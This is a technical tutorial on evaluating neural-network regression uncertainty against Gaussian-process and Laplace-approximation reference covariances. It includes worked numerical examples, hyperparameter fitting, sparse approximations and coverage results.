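# Checking a neural network's regression uncertainty against Gaussian processes and the Laplace approximation

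## What a predictive covariance says and how it can be wrong

Regression is the task of predicting a number from known inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and age. A neural network learns to do this by adjusting its weights to fit a set of examples, and it usually returns one number per input. Many uses also require knowing how far off that number may be and whether the errors at different inputs tend to go together. A predictive covariance matrix describes both. It has a row and a column for every input of interest, with the variance of each prediction on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of predictions off it. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, gives this matrix exactly under stated assumptions. The Laplace approximation derives one from the curvature of a trained network's loss. Both can serve as standards for judging a covariance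 obtained from a deep network in another way.

### The function and the noise

The usual starting point is the equation

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is a measured outcome, $f$ is an unknown function of the input $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is observation noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise may have the same spread everywhere (homoscedastic) or a spread that changes with the input (heteroscedastic). A finite set of noisy measurements never pins $f$ down completely. Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, describe what remains open by a joint Gaussian distribution over the function's values at any chosen set of inputs. Its mean $\mu(x)$ is the prediction, and $\Sigma(x,x')$ is the predictive covariance. The predictive variance at $x$ is the diagonal entry $\Sigma(x,x)$, and the predictive correlation is

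$$\rho(x,x') = \frac{\Sigma(x,x')}{\sqrt{\Sigma(x,x)\,\Sigma(x',x')}} .$$

A correlation near 1 means that if the true function lies above the prediction at $x$, it almost certainly lies above it at $x'$ too. If the correlation is zero, knowing the direction of the error at one input doesn't help predict its direction at the other.

A straight line through the origin, $f(x) = ax$, is a simple example. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) uses it to show a flaw in common tests. Suppose the data leave the slope $a$ uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in $f(x)$ is then $x$ times the error in the slope. The variance of $f$ is 0.04 at $x=1$ and 0.16 at $x=2$, and the covariance between the two values is 0.08. Their correlation is exactly 1 because both errors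 come from the error in the slope.

The 0.04 and 0.16 are epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function that more data would reduce. The noise variance of 0.25 is aleatoric, because measurements would scatter around the line even if we knew $a$ exactly. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to popularize this distinction in deep learning. It argued that large data sets remove most of the epistemic part, but that only the epistemic part can reveal inputs unlike the training data. How much counts as noise depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion, whereas in standard quantum mechanics no richer model removes the randomness of radioactive decay.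 Regression on tabular data is usually more like the die roll, because an extra input column can explain variation previously treated as noise. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) accordingly treats the split as a modelling convention.

Whatever the convention, the two parts add. The law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid f)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid f]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

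For the line, a new measurement at $x=1$ has variance $0.25+0.04=0.29$, and one at $x=2$ has $0.25+0.16=0.41$. Statisticians make the same distinction between a confidence interval, which should contain $f(x)$, and a prediction interval, which should contain the next $y$.

Covariances can therefore be compared only if they all include the noise variance or all exclude it. Otherwise the error is large, and it affects correlations as well as variances. Independent noise adds to the diagonal of the covariance matrix and leaves the other entries unchanged, so it shrinks correlations. In the example, the correlation between $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ is 1, while the correlation between new measurements at the same two inputs is $0.08/\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.41}$, about 0.23. Comparing the first figure from one method with the second from another would show a large disagreement where none exists.

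Covariances with and without noise are easy to confuse because papers and software use both. Wang and colleagues add the noise variance to a Gaussian process's covariance when they predict $y$, but leave it out when they compute correlations of $f$. The software library BoTorch leaves the noise out of a posterior unless the user asks for it. In the related library GPyTorch, calling the model gives the variance of $f$, and the user must pass the result through the likelihood to get the variance of $y$, as Predictive Science Lab's *Gaussian Process Regression with Noise* demonstrates.

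The noise estimate needs as much care as the convention. *Ribbon* (2026) describes a sensible protocol for comparing several methods. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each method's draws of $f$ and uses the same formula for the noise variance in every method, the average squared residual on the training data. But a network that has partly fitted the noise leaves small training residuals, so this estimate is too low. Sluijterman and colleagues use separate validation data for one of their methods. Squared errors on fresh data include epistemic error as well as noise, so they subtract the estimated epistemic variance at each point and set negative results to zero.

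### Prior, posterior, and what training leaves out

The 0.2 for the slope has to come from somewhere, and in the Bayesian account it comes from two ingredients. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights (or directly over functions) that expresses which values are plausible before any data. The likelihood states how probable the measured outcomes are for each setting of the weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to give the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data. To predict a new outcome $y_*$ at input $x_*$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings $\theta$, each in proportion to its posterior probability given the data $\mathcal{D}$:

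$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\big[\, p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\,\big] .$$

The result is the posterior predictive distribution. Its noise comes from the distribution inside the brackets, and its epistemic uncertainty comes from the spread of the posterior over which the average runs.

If the line's slope has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the squares of the training inputs add up to 6, then the inverse of the slope's posterior variance is $6/0.25 + 1 = 25$, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Each new measurement away from $x=0$ increases this inverse variance, so the epistemic part shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, while the noise variance stays the same.

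A deep network has far too many weights for this. As Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax*, explain, the integral that normalises the posterior is usually intractable, and ordinary training sidesteps it by looking only for the posterior's highest point. For regression the training procedure typically minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i,\theta)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2 ,$$

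a sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights that practitioners call weight decay. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, this expression equals the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant and an overall factor, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Minimising it therefore finds the most probable weights, the maximum a posteriori or MAP weights.

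Training finds the MAP weights but doesn't measure how wide the posterior is around them, so a narrow posterior and a broad one with the same MAP weights give the same network. In Kendall and Gal's sum of variances above, the epistemic term measures how much predictions differ between plausible weight settings, so it is zero when there is only one setting. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) describes a network with a single weight setting as "unable to capture any epistemic uncertainty". *Machine Learning-Driven Analysis of kSZ Maps to Predict CMB Optical Depth τ* (2025), a cosmology paper, uses the Laplace approximation because standard training supplies only a point estimate.

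Training a network to predict $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ together by maximum likelihood does not capture its uncertainty about the function, although many people read $\sigma^2(x)$ as the network's uncertainty. According to *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025), the loss reaches its minimum exactly where $\sigma^2(x)$ equals the true noise variance, so even a perfectly trained $\sigma^2(x)$ would describe only the noise.

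Training also does not determine the overall scale of the epistemic part of the covariance, because the penalty $\lambda$ fixes only the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. If we quadruple both in the example, to a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 4, the fitted slope stays the same, but the posterior precision falls from 25 to 6.25 and the slope's standard deviation doubles to 0.4. Anyone who builds a covariance on top of a trained network therefore has to choose this scale separately, and a poor choice makes every variance wrong.

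### Scale, ordering and correlation

A predictive covariance matrix combines the standard deviation of each prediction with the correlations between predictions. It can be wrong in its overall scale, its ranking of inputs by uncertainty, or its correlations, and a matrix that is accurate in one of these respects may be very inaccurate in another.

Scale is the easiest of these to describe, using coverage, which is the share of true values that fall inside a method's intervals. A 95% interval should contain 95% of them, and for a Gaussian error it extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side. If a method reports half the true standard deviation, its 95% interval extends only 0.98 true standard deviations to either side and contains about 67% of values, so the method is overconfident. If it reports twice the true standard deviation, it is underconfident, and its intervals contain 99.99%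 of values but are of little use because they exclude hardly anything. Calibration is the broader requirement that stated and observed frequencies agree at every level. Haußmann and colleagues warn that a model can have correct coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others.

Multiplying every variance by the same constant can correct their scale but not their ordering. The ordering is wrong when a method assigns smaller variances to inputs where the function is poorly known than to inputs where it is well known. Sluijterman and colleagues found this error on simulated data with two clusters of training inputs and few points between them. They compared the bootstrap, which trains many networks on resampled copies of the data and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of one network at prediction time and treats the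 resulting variation as epistemic uncertainty. The bootstrap's intervals for $f$ were wider in the sparse region, whereas dropout's were narrower there than near the clusters. Ordering matters because many decisions depend only on it, such as which cases to pass to a human expert or where to measure next. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores methods mainly by rank correlation, which ignores scale.

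Errors in the correlations don't affect a single prediction, but they matter when a question involves two. In the line example, the difference $f(2)-f(1)$ equals the slope, so its standard deviation is 0.2. Someone who had both variances right but assumed the two errors were independent would get $\sqrt{0.16+0.04}$, about 0.45, which is more than twice the true value. For the sum $f(1)+f(2)$, the same mistake again gives 0.45, but the true value is 0.6, so here it understates the uncertainty. Wrong correlations can also lead to poor choices of new measurements, because testing one input teaches something about another only through the correlation between them. Wang and colleagues attribute the neglect of correlations in machine learning to the difficulty of checking them. The obvious score is the joint probability that a model assigns to a batch of outcomes, but they found that this depends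 almost entirely on the individual variances, and that randomly picked inputs are usually too far apart to be strongly correlated.

### Why held-out data do not settle the question

The usual way to test uncertainty estimates is to compute prediction intervals for held-out data and count how many outcomes fall inside them. This is a fair test of the total spread, but it can't show whether the epistemic part is right, because the outcomes also include noise.

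In the line example, noise can hide an error in the function's uncertainty. Suppose a method reports a standard deviation of 0.1 for $f(1)$ instead of 0.2. Its 95% confidence intervals for the function then cover the truth only 67% of the time. For the outcome $y$ at the same input, the method reports a variance of $0.25+0.01=0.26$ instead of the true 0.29, and its 95% prediction intervals still cover about 94% of outcomes. With 100 held-out points, chance alone moves the observed coverage by about two percentage points, so the shortfall would go unnoticed.

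Sluijterman and colleagues simulated data from a known function, so they could check the intervals for the function as well as for the outcomes. They drew 100 data sets of 1,000 training points from a cubic curve with Gaussian noise. Both the bootstrap and dropout gave held-out coverage close to the nominal 80% and 90% every time, but their 80% intervals for the function contained the truth in every simulation at some inputs and in hardly any at others. With outcomes simulated from the Boston Housing data, a standard benchmark of 506 records, coverage of the outcomes was again close to target, while the bootstrap's intervals for the function contained the truth too seldom and dropout's too often. Held-out coverage can even favour the worse method. In the experiment with the two clusters, it was 83% for dropout and 87% for the bootstrap against a target of 80%, so dropout scored better despite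 its inverted ordering. This is partly because dropout can be tuned to score well. With one output, Sluijterman and colleagues note, adjusting two of its settings brings the coverage close to almost any desired value.

Even if we knew the true function $f$, one data set would still not be enough to check calibration. In the straight-line example, a perfectly calibrated 95% interval contains the true function at every input or at none, depending on whether the estimated slope is close enough to the true one. The 95% is the proportion of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the function, and most people have only one data set. Good coverage of outcomes also doesn't show that the model is right. Haußmann and colleagues note that a method can reach correct coverage even when the true process lies outside the class of functions it can represent.

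Checking a network's covariance entry by entry requires a reference covariance. The ideal reference is the true posterior, but computing it requires the prior and the noise process that generated the data, and Wizgall and colleagues observe that neither is available for real data. They therefore keep the inputs of 13 real data sets and generate new outcomes from a known prior with known noise, so the posterior is correct by construction. When the outcomes are not simulated, a Gaussian process or a Laplace approximation can serve as the reference. Each depends on its own assumptions about the prior and the noise, so if its covariance differs from the network's, either one may be wrong.

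Because of that possibility, one first computes the Gaussian process covariance and checks that the process itself fits the data. One then obtains the network's covariance from a Laplace approximation, an ensemble of networks or the network's own outputs. The variances are compared first, especially in gaps between the data and far from the data, followed by the correlations and the decisions that depend on them.

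## Computing the covariance with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on the unknown function, whereas a Bayesian treatment of a neural network puts one on the weights. The standard text is *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006). Its second chapter, *Regression*, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. In regression, these variables are the function's values $f(x)$, one for each possible input. We never have to handle the whole function, because calculations involve only the training inputs and the inputs where we want predictions.

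### The kernel

A mean function and a kernel specify the process completely. The mean function is the prior guess at $f$, usually zero because one can subtract the average from the data first. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$. It has to be positive semi-definite, meaning that no weighted sum of function values may come out with a negative variance. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

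$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of $f$ at any single input before we have data. The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. The function values at two inputs have a prior correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are one length-scale apart, and 0.01 when they are three length-scales apart. The hyperparameters of the model are $\sigma_f^2$, $\ell$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

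Functions drawn from this prior are infinitely smooth, which is a strong assumption. Matérn kernels relax it with an extra parameter that controls how many times the functions can be differentiated. Inputs with several columns commonly have a separate length-scale for each column, so that a column with a very long one has almost no influence. A kernel can also come from the architecture of a very wide neural network, and Guo (2021), in *A brief note on understanding neural networks as Gaussian processes*, uses the same prediction formulas for that case.

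### Conditioning on the data

Let $X$ stand for the training inputs and $*$ for the test inputs, and write $K_{XX}$, $K_{*X}$ and $K_{**}$ for the matrices of kernel values between them. The measurements are $y = f_X + \varepsilon$. Under the prior, measurements and unknown test values are jointly Gaussian:

$$\begin{bmatrix} y \\ f_* \end{bmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \begin{bmatrix} K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I & K_{X*} \\ K_{*X} & K_{**} \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

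The noise variance appears only in the top left block, because independent noise affects the measurements and nothing else. The posterior is the distribution of $f_*$ once $y$ is known. To find it, split $f_*$ into a part that the measurements determine and a remainder:

$$f_* = By + r, \qquad B = K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}.$$

This choice of $B$ makes the remainder uncorrelated with the measurements, since

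$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,y) = K_{*X} - B\,(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I) = 0 .$$

For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so learning $y$ tells us nothing about $r$. Knowing $y$ therefore fixes the first part at $By$ and leaves the distribution of $r$ as it was. The posterior mean is $By$, and the posterior covariance is the covariance of $r$, which equals $\operatorname{Cov}(r,f_*)$ because $r$ is uncorrelated with $By$:

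$$\mu_* = K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \Sigma_* = K_{**} - K_{*X}(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{X*}.$$

The second formula gives the reference covariance. Its first term, $K_{**}$, is the prior covariance of the test values. The second term is the reduction due to the training data. Its outer matrices, $K_{*X}$ and $K_{X*}$, hold the covariances between test and training values, so a training point far from every test point contributes almost nothing. The inverse in the middle makes the whole term shrink as the noise variance grows. It also makes two training points close together contribute less than two far apart, because they provide much the same information.

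The earlier straight-line example is a special case. If the slope has prior variance 1, the kernel is $k(x,x') = xx'$. With noise variance 0.25 and training inputs whose squares sum to 6, the formula gives $xx'(1 - 6/6.25) = 0.04\,xx'$. This matches the variances of 0.04 at $x=1$ and 0.16 at $x=2$ found by working with the slope.

Both formulas concern the function. To get the covariance of new measurements, add $\sigma^2$ to the diagonal of $\Sigma_*$.

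### An example worked by hand

We use a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1 and signal variance 1, noise variance 0.1, and two training inputs, 0 and 2. We want the covariance of $f$ at 1, 1.5 and 4. The point 1 is midway between the training inputs, 1.5 is closer to 2, and 4 is well outside the training range.

The training inputs are two length-scales apart, so their prior covariance is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, and

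$$K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I = \begin{bmatrix} 1.1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1.1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad (K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.923 & -0.114 \\ -0.114 & 0.923 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The covariances between test and training values, with one row for each test input, are

$$K_{*X} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.607 & 0.607 \\ 0.325 & 0.882 \\ 0.000 & 0.135 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out and subtracting gives the posterior covariance (rounded only at the end):

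$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.882 & 0.011 \\ 0.882 & 1 & 0.044 \\ 0.011 & 0.044 & 1 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{prior}} - \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 0.596 & 0.593 & 0.067 \\ 0.593 & 0.751 & 0.105 \\ 0.067 & 0.105 & 0.017 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{explained by the data}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.404 & 0.290 & -0.056 \\ 0.290 & 0.249 & -0.061 \\ -0.056 & -0.061 & 0.983 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The variance is 0.404 at the midpoint and 0.249 at 1.5. At 4, two length-scales beyond the last measurement, it is 0.983, almost back to the prior value of 1. Far from the data, the variance approaches the signal variance, regardless of the data near the origin.

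Dividing each covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. Between $f(1)$ and $f(1.5)$ it is $0.290/\sqrt{0.404 \times 0.249} = 0.91$. Both inputs lie in the same gap, so if the function is above its predicted value at one, it is very likely above it at the other. Between $f(1)$ and $f(4)$ the correlation is $-0.09$. Their prior covariance was slightly positive, and the measurement at 2, which lies between them, changed the sign. Rasmussen and Williams explain that, with noise-free data, a smooth function that has to pass through a known point and is below the mean on one side of it tends to be above the mean on the other.

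The function's rise between 1 and 1.5, $f(1.5)-f(1)$, has variance $0.404 + 0.249 - 2 \times 0.290 = 0.074$, a standard deviation of 0.27. Treating the errors at the two points as independent would give a variance of 0.653, a standard deviation of 0.81. The data constrain this rise much more tightly than they constrain the function's height in the gap.

### What the covariance depends on

The measurements $y$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the covariance. In the example, each measurement has a weight of 0.491 in the prediction at $x=1$. If both measurements equal 1, the prediction is 0.98, and if they are 1 and $-1$, it is 0. The covariance matrix is the one above in both cases. Graziani and Ngom (2025) note in *Kernel Model Validation* that the covariance depends on the observation locations but not directly on the observations. With fixed hyperparameters,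 surprising measurements therefore do not widen a Gaussian process's error bars, even when two neighbouring measurements disagree by ten noise standard deviations.

Another property concerns added data. If we add one measurement at an input $z$, the covariance changes to

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}(x,x') = \Sigma(x,x') - \frac{\Sigma(x,z)\,\Sigma(z,x')}{\Sigma(z,z)+\sigma^2}.$$

For a variance, where $x=x'$, the subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so the variance can only fall or stay the same. A third measurement at $x=1$ would reduce the variance there from 0.404 to 0.080. It would also reduce the variance at 1.5 from 0.249 to 0.082, and at 4 only from 0.983 to 0.977. The variance of any weighted combination of function values, such as a sum or difference, also never rises. Lin (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes*, describes this as the covariance shrinking in the Loewner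 order. Individual covariances and correlations can still grow in magnitude. In the example, the data raised the correlation between $f(1)$ and $f(1.5)$ from 0.88 to 0.91, and the covariance of $f(1)$ and $f(4)$ changed sign and grew in magnitude.

Both properties depend on the Gaussian prior, the Gaussian noise and the fixed hyperparameters. They are useful for testing code that computes the reference, but less so for testing a network, because its variance may well rise at some inputs after retraining on more data. A Gaussian process's variance can also rise if we refit its hyperparameters and the new data lead to a shorter length-scale.

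The length-scale has a large effect. For the midpoint of the two training inputs, the calculation reduces to

$$\Sigma(1,1) = 1 - \frac{2\,k(0,1)^2}{1.1 + k(0,2)},$$

and with length-scales of 0.5, 1 and 2 the variance is 0.967, 0.404 and 0.087. A model with the short length-scale treats the midpoint as almost unknown, while the long one treats it as nearly measured. The form of the kernel matters too. A Matérn kernel for functions that can be differentiated only once gives 0.623 at length-scale 1, half as much again as the squared exponential. A comparison between a network and a Gaussian process is therefore always a comparison with one particular kernel and one particular set of hyperparameters.

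### Fitting the hyperparameters

Expert knowledge occasionally fixes the hyperparameters, but usually they have to come from the data. The standard method maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the training measurements after averaging over all functions in the prior. Since $y$ is Gaussian with covariance $C = K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I$, the logarithm has a closed form:

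$$\log p(y \mid X) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\, y^\top C^{-1} y}_{\text{fit}} \;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac12 \log |C|}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training points. The fit term is close to zero when the measurements look typical of the prior and strongly negative when they do not. The determinant $|C|$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible data sets. A flexible model can accommodate many of them and must give each a lower probability, so the complexity term counts against it.

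The table shows how the terms trade off for the example's two training points. It covers two possible pairs of measurements, with the signal variance fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 0.1.

| Length-scale | Variance of $f(1)$ | Complexity term | Fit, $y=(1,1)$ | Total, $y=(1,1)$ | Fit, $y=(1,-1)$ | Total, $y=(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.967 | −0.095 | −0.909 | −2.842 | −0.909 | −2.843 |
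| 1 | 0.404 | −0.088 | −0.809 | −2.735 | −1.037 | −2.962 |
| 2 | 0.087 | +0.086 | −0.586 | −2.338 | −2.026 | −3.778 |

The complexity term always favours the long length-scale. When the measurements agree, the fit term also favours it, and a length-scale of 2 has the highest total. When they have opposite signs, a slowly varying function explains them badly, and the poor fit outweighs the advantage in the complexity term.

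The measurements do affect the covariance, through the fitted hyperparameters. The variance at the midpoint is 0.087 when the two measurements agree and 0.967 when they are opposite. With only two points, the likelihood keeps rising as the length-scale grows without limit in the first case, and as it shrinks to zero in the second. Fitted values can be unreliable in larger problems too, so they need checking before anyone uses the covariance as a standard.

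With more data the method can recover sensible values. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with length-scale 1, signal standard deviation 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at 0.3 and at 3 and refitted the other two hyperparameters. With the short length-scale the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because the function could bend to pass through every point. With the long one it rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values than in either refit. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, notes that shortening the length-scale can bring the fit as close to the data as one likes, but a closer fit does not by itself raise the marginal likelihood. An error in the length-scale moves uncertainty between the function and the noise, and held-out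 data test that split poorly.

In practice the procedure runs as follows.

1. Centre the outputs and rescale each input column to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Choose a kernel and starting values. With a length-scale for every input, a problem with 21 inputs has 23 hyperparameters once we count the signal and noise variances.
3. Factorise $C = LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular (the Cholesky decomposition). This is faster and numerically more stable than inverting $C$. The fit term needs only two triangular solves, and $\tfrac12\log|C|$ is the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal of $L$.
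4. Compute the gradient with respect to each hyperparameter $\theta_j$ and pass it to a standard optimiser, working with the logarithms of the hyperparameters so that they stay positive. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, gives the gradient as
$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_j} = \tfrac12\, y^\top C^{-1}\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta_j}C^{-1}y - \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}\!\left(C^{-1}\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta_j}\right).$$
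5. Repeat from several starting points, keep the solution with the highest marginal likelihood, and put its hyperparameters into the formula for $\Sigma_*$.

This covariance treats the fitted hyperparameters as known. On small data sets they are uncertain, and the reference omits that uncertainty. Sampling the hyperparameters from their posterior would include it, but requires repeating the whole computation for each sample.

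### Cost, and what sparse approximations change

The Cholesky decomposition takes about $n^3/6$ operations for $n$ training cases, and memory grows with $n^2$, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight and the memory by four. One of the textbook's examples predicts a robot arm's torques from 44,484 training cases. The covariance matrix would fill about 16 gigabytes in double precision, and one factorisation would take about 15 trillion operations. The optimiser needs a new factorisation at every step.

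Sparse approximations reduce the cost to the order of $nm^2$ by passing all information through the function's values at $m$ inducing inputs, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Write $u$ for those values and $Q_{ab} = K_{au}K_{uu}^{-1}K_{ub}$ for the part of the prior covariance that they account for. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, showed that the older methods amount to exact inference under a changed prior. The simplest, called subset of regressors, replaces $K$ by $Q$ everywhere. Its covariance is $K_{*u}MK_{u*}$, with $M = (\sigma^{-2}K_{uX}K_{Xu}+K_{uu})^{-1}$. The deterministic training conditional (DTC) keeps the exact prior for the test values, which adds a term:

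$$\Sigma_{\text{DTC}} = K_{**} - Q_{**} + K_{*u}MK_{u*}.$$

The added $K_{**}-Q_{**}$ is the prior uncertainty that would remain even if we knew $u$ exactly. It grows to the full prior variance far from the inducing inputs. The example shows how much this term matters. With a single inducing input at 2 and the hyperparameters unchanged, the results are these:

| Method | Variance of $f(1)$ | Variance of $f(1.5)$ | Variance of $f(4)$ | Correlation of $f(1)$ and $f(1.5)$ |
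|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.404 | 0.249 | 0.983 | 0.91 |
| Subset of regressors | 0.033 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| DTC | 0.665 | 0.291 | 0.983 | 0.90 |

Subset of regressors gives its smallest variance where there are no data. It also makes every pair of function values perfectly correlated, because a single random number determines the whole function. DTC gives the correct variance at 4 but too large a variance at 1, because the inducing input at 2 captures little of the information from the measurement at 0. Adding a second inducing input at 0 makes DTC exact, but subset of regressors still gives a variance of only 0.002 at 4, so it is unusable as a reference.

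Variational free energy (VFE), the variational method of Titsias, is the usual choice today. It approximates the posterior and leaves the prior unchanged, and *Triply-Scalable Equivariant Gaussian Process Modeling* (2026) describes it as exact once the inducing variables fully represent the training covariance. *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) explains that for regression with constant noise, VFE gives the same predictions as DTC, so the last row of the table applies to it too. VFE differs in its objective for fitting hyperparameters, which adds a penalty for the prior variance at the training points that the inducing inputs do not account for. This penalty makes the objective a true lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

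The rival method, FITC (fully independent training conditional), treats the missed variance as extra noise that varies with the input. It often predicts more accurately than DTC, but it distorts the noise estimate. *Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) compared FITC with VFE on a robotics benchmark with 32 inputs and 7,168 training points, using 40 inducing inputs. An exact Gaussian process on 2,048 of the points estimated the noise standard deviation at 0.196, while FITC estimated it at 0.004. Started from FITC's solution, VFE estimated it at 0.213 and predicted as well as FITC. Started from random values, VFE failed, with a noise estimate of 1 and a test error nearly five times as large. The paper recommends VFE with careful initialisation. VFE is especially preferable for a reference covariance, because a noise variance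 near zero invalidates the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty, but it still tends to overestimate the noise. A sensible precaution is to compute the exact covariance on a few thousand points with the same hyperparameters and check whether the sparse method reproduces it when run on those points.

Iterative solvers avoid inducing inputs. They keep the exact model and solve its linear equations to a chosen tolerance by repeated matrix multiplication. Lin applied such solvers to data sets of up to five million examples, using special structure in the kernel matrix for the largest. One of these solvers, based on stochastic gradient descent, often gives good predictions before it has converged. Lin finds that its predictive distribution is close to the exact one both where data are plentiful and far from the data, so the place to check it is at the edges of the data.

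## Checking the Gaussian process before using it as the standard

A Gaussian process gives the correct covariance for functions drawn from its prior and measured with the noise it assumes. For any other function it still gives a covariance, but the resulting intervals may contain the true value far less often than they should. One therefore has to check how well the process describes the data before comparing a network with it.

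### When the assumptions hold

Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, simulated the favourable case, where the true function came from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and the fitted model used the same kernel, hyperparameters and noise level. Each of the ten data sets had 500 training and 1,000 test points. The 90%, 95% and 99% prediction intervals missed 10.3%, 4.9% and 1.0% of the test outcomes, almost exactly the nominal rates. The noise alone, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would make a 90% interval 0.33 wide. The average interval was 1.22 wide, so the simulation mainly tested the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

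These rates are averages over functions drawn from the prior, and coverage for one fixed function can be higher or lower. For the straight line whose slope has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, the prior pulls the estimated slope towards zero, so the posterior mean is 0.96 times the least-squares estimate. Over repeated data sets with true slope $a$, the posterior mean scatters around $0.96a$ with a standard deviation of 0.196. The posterior variance of 0.04 is the sum of the variance of this scatter, 0.0384, and the squared bias averaged over the prior, 0.0016. For a slope far from zero, the squared bias is larger than this average, so the 95% interval covers the true slope less often. Its coverage is 95.4% for a slope of 0, 95.0% for a slope of 1 and 91.3% for a slope of 3.

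Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, derived the corresponding formula for Gaussian processes with many data points. At any single input,

$$\text{coverage} \approx \Phi(u+b) - \Phi(-u+b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For a 95% interval, $u$ is 1.96 times the ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the scatter of the posterior mean, and $b$ is the bias divided by that scatter. For the line, more data shrink the bias faster than the scatter, so coverage approaches 95% whatever the slope. A Gaussian process fits finer detail as data accumulate, and its bias can stay as large as the scatter or outgrow it.

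### When the kernel is too smooth

Which of these happens depends on how the smoothness of the kernel compares with that of the true function. Yang and colleagues worked this out for Matérn kernels with one input, assuming that the noise variance is known and that the prior variance changes with the sample size at a suitable rate. If the true function is smoother than the kernel assumes, the bias vanishes but the intervals still allow for it, so they are slightly too wide. A 95% interval then covers 97.6% of the time for a kernel of smoothness 2 and 96.9% for smoothness 3. If the two smoothness levels match, coverage depends on the function and can take any value. If the function is rougher than the kernel assumes, coverage falls to zero for some functions as data accumulate.

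Yang and colleagues also simulated a rough function and checked bands meant to contain the whole curve. With a very rough Matérn kernel (order 0.15), the 90% band contained the curve in 93.9% of 1,000 data sets of 200 points and in 99.3% of those with 2,000 points. With a smoother kernel (order 1.2), the band never contained the whole curve at any sample size.

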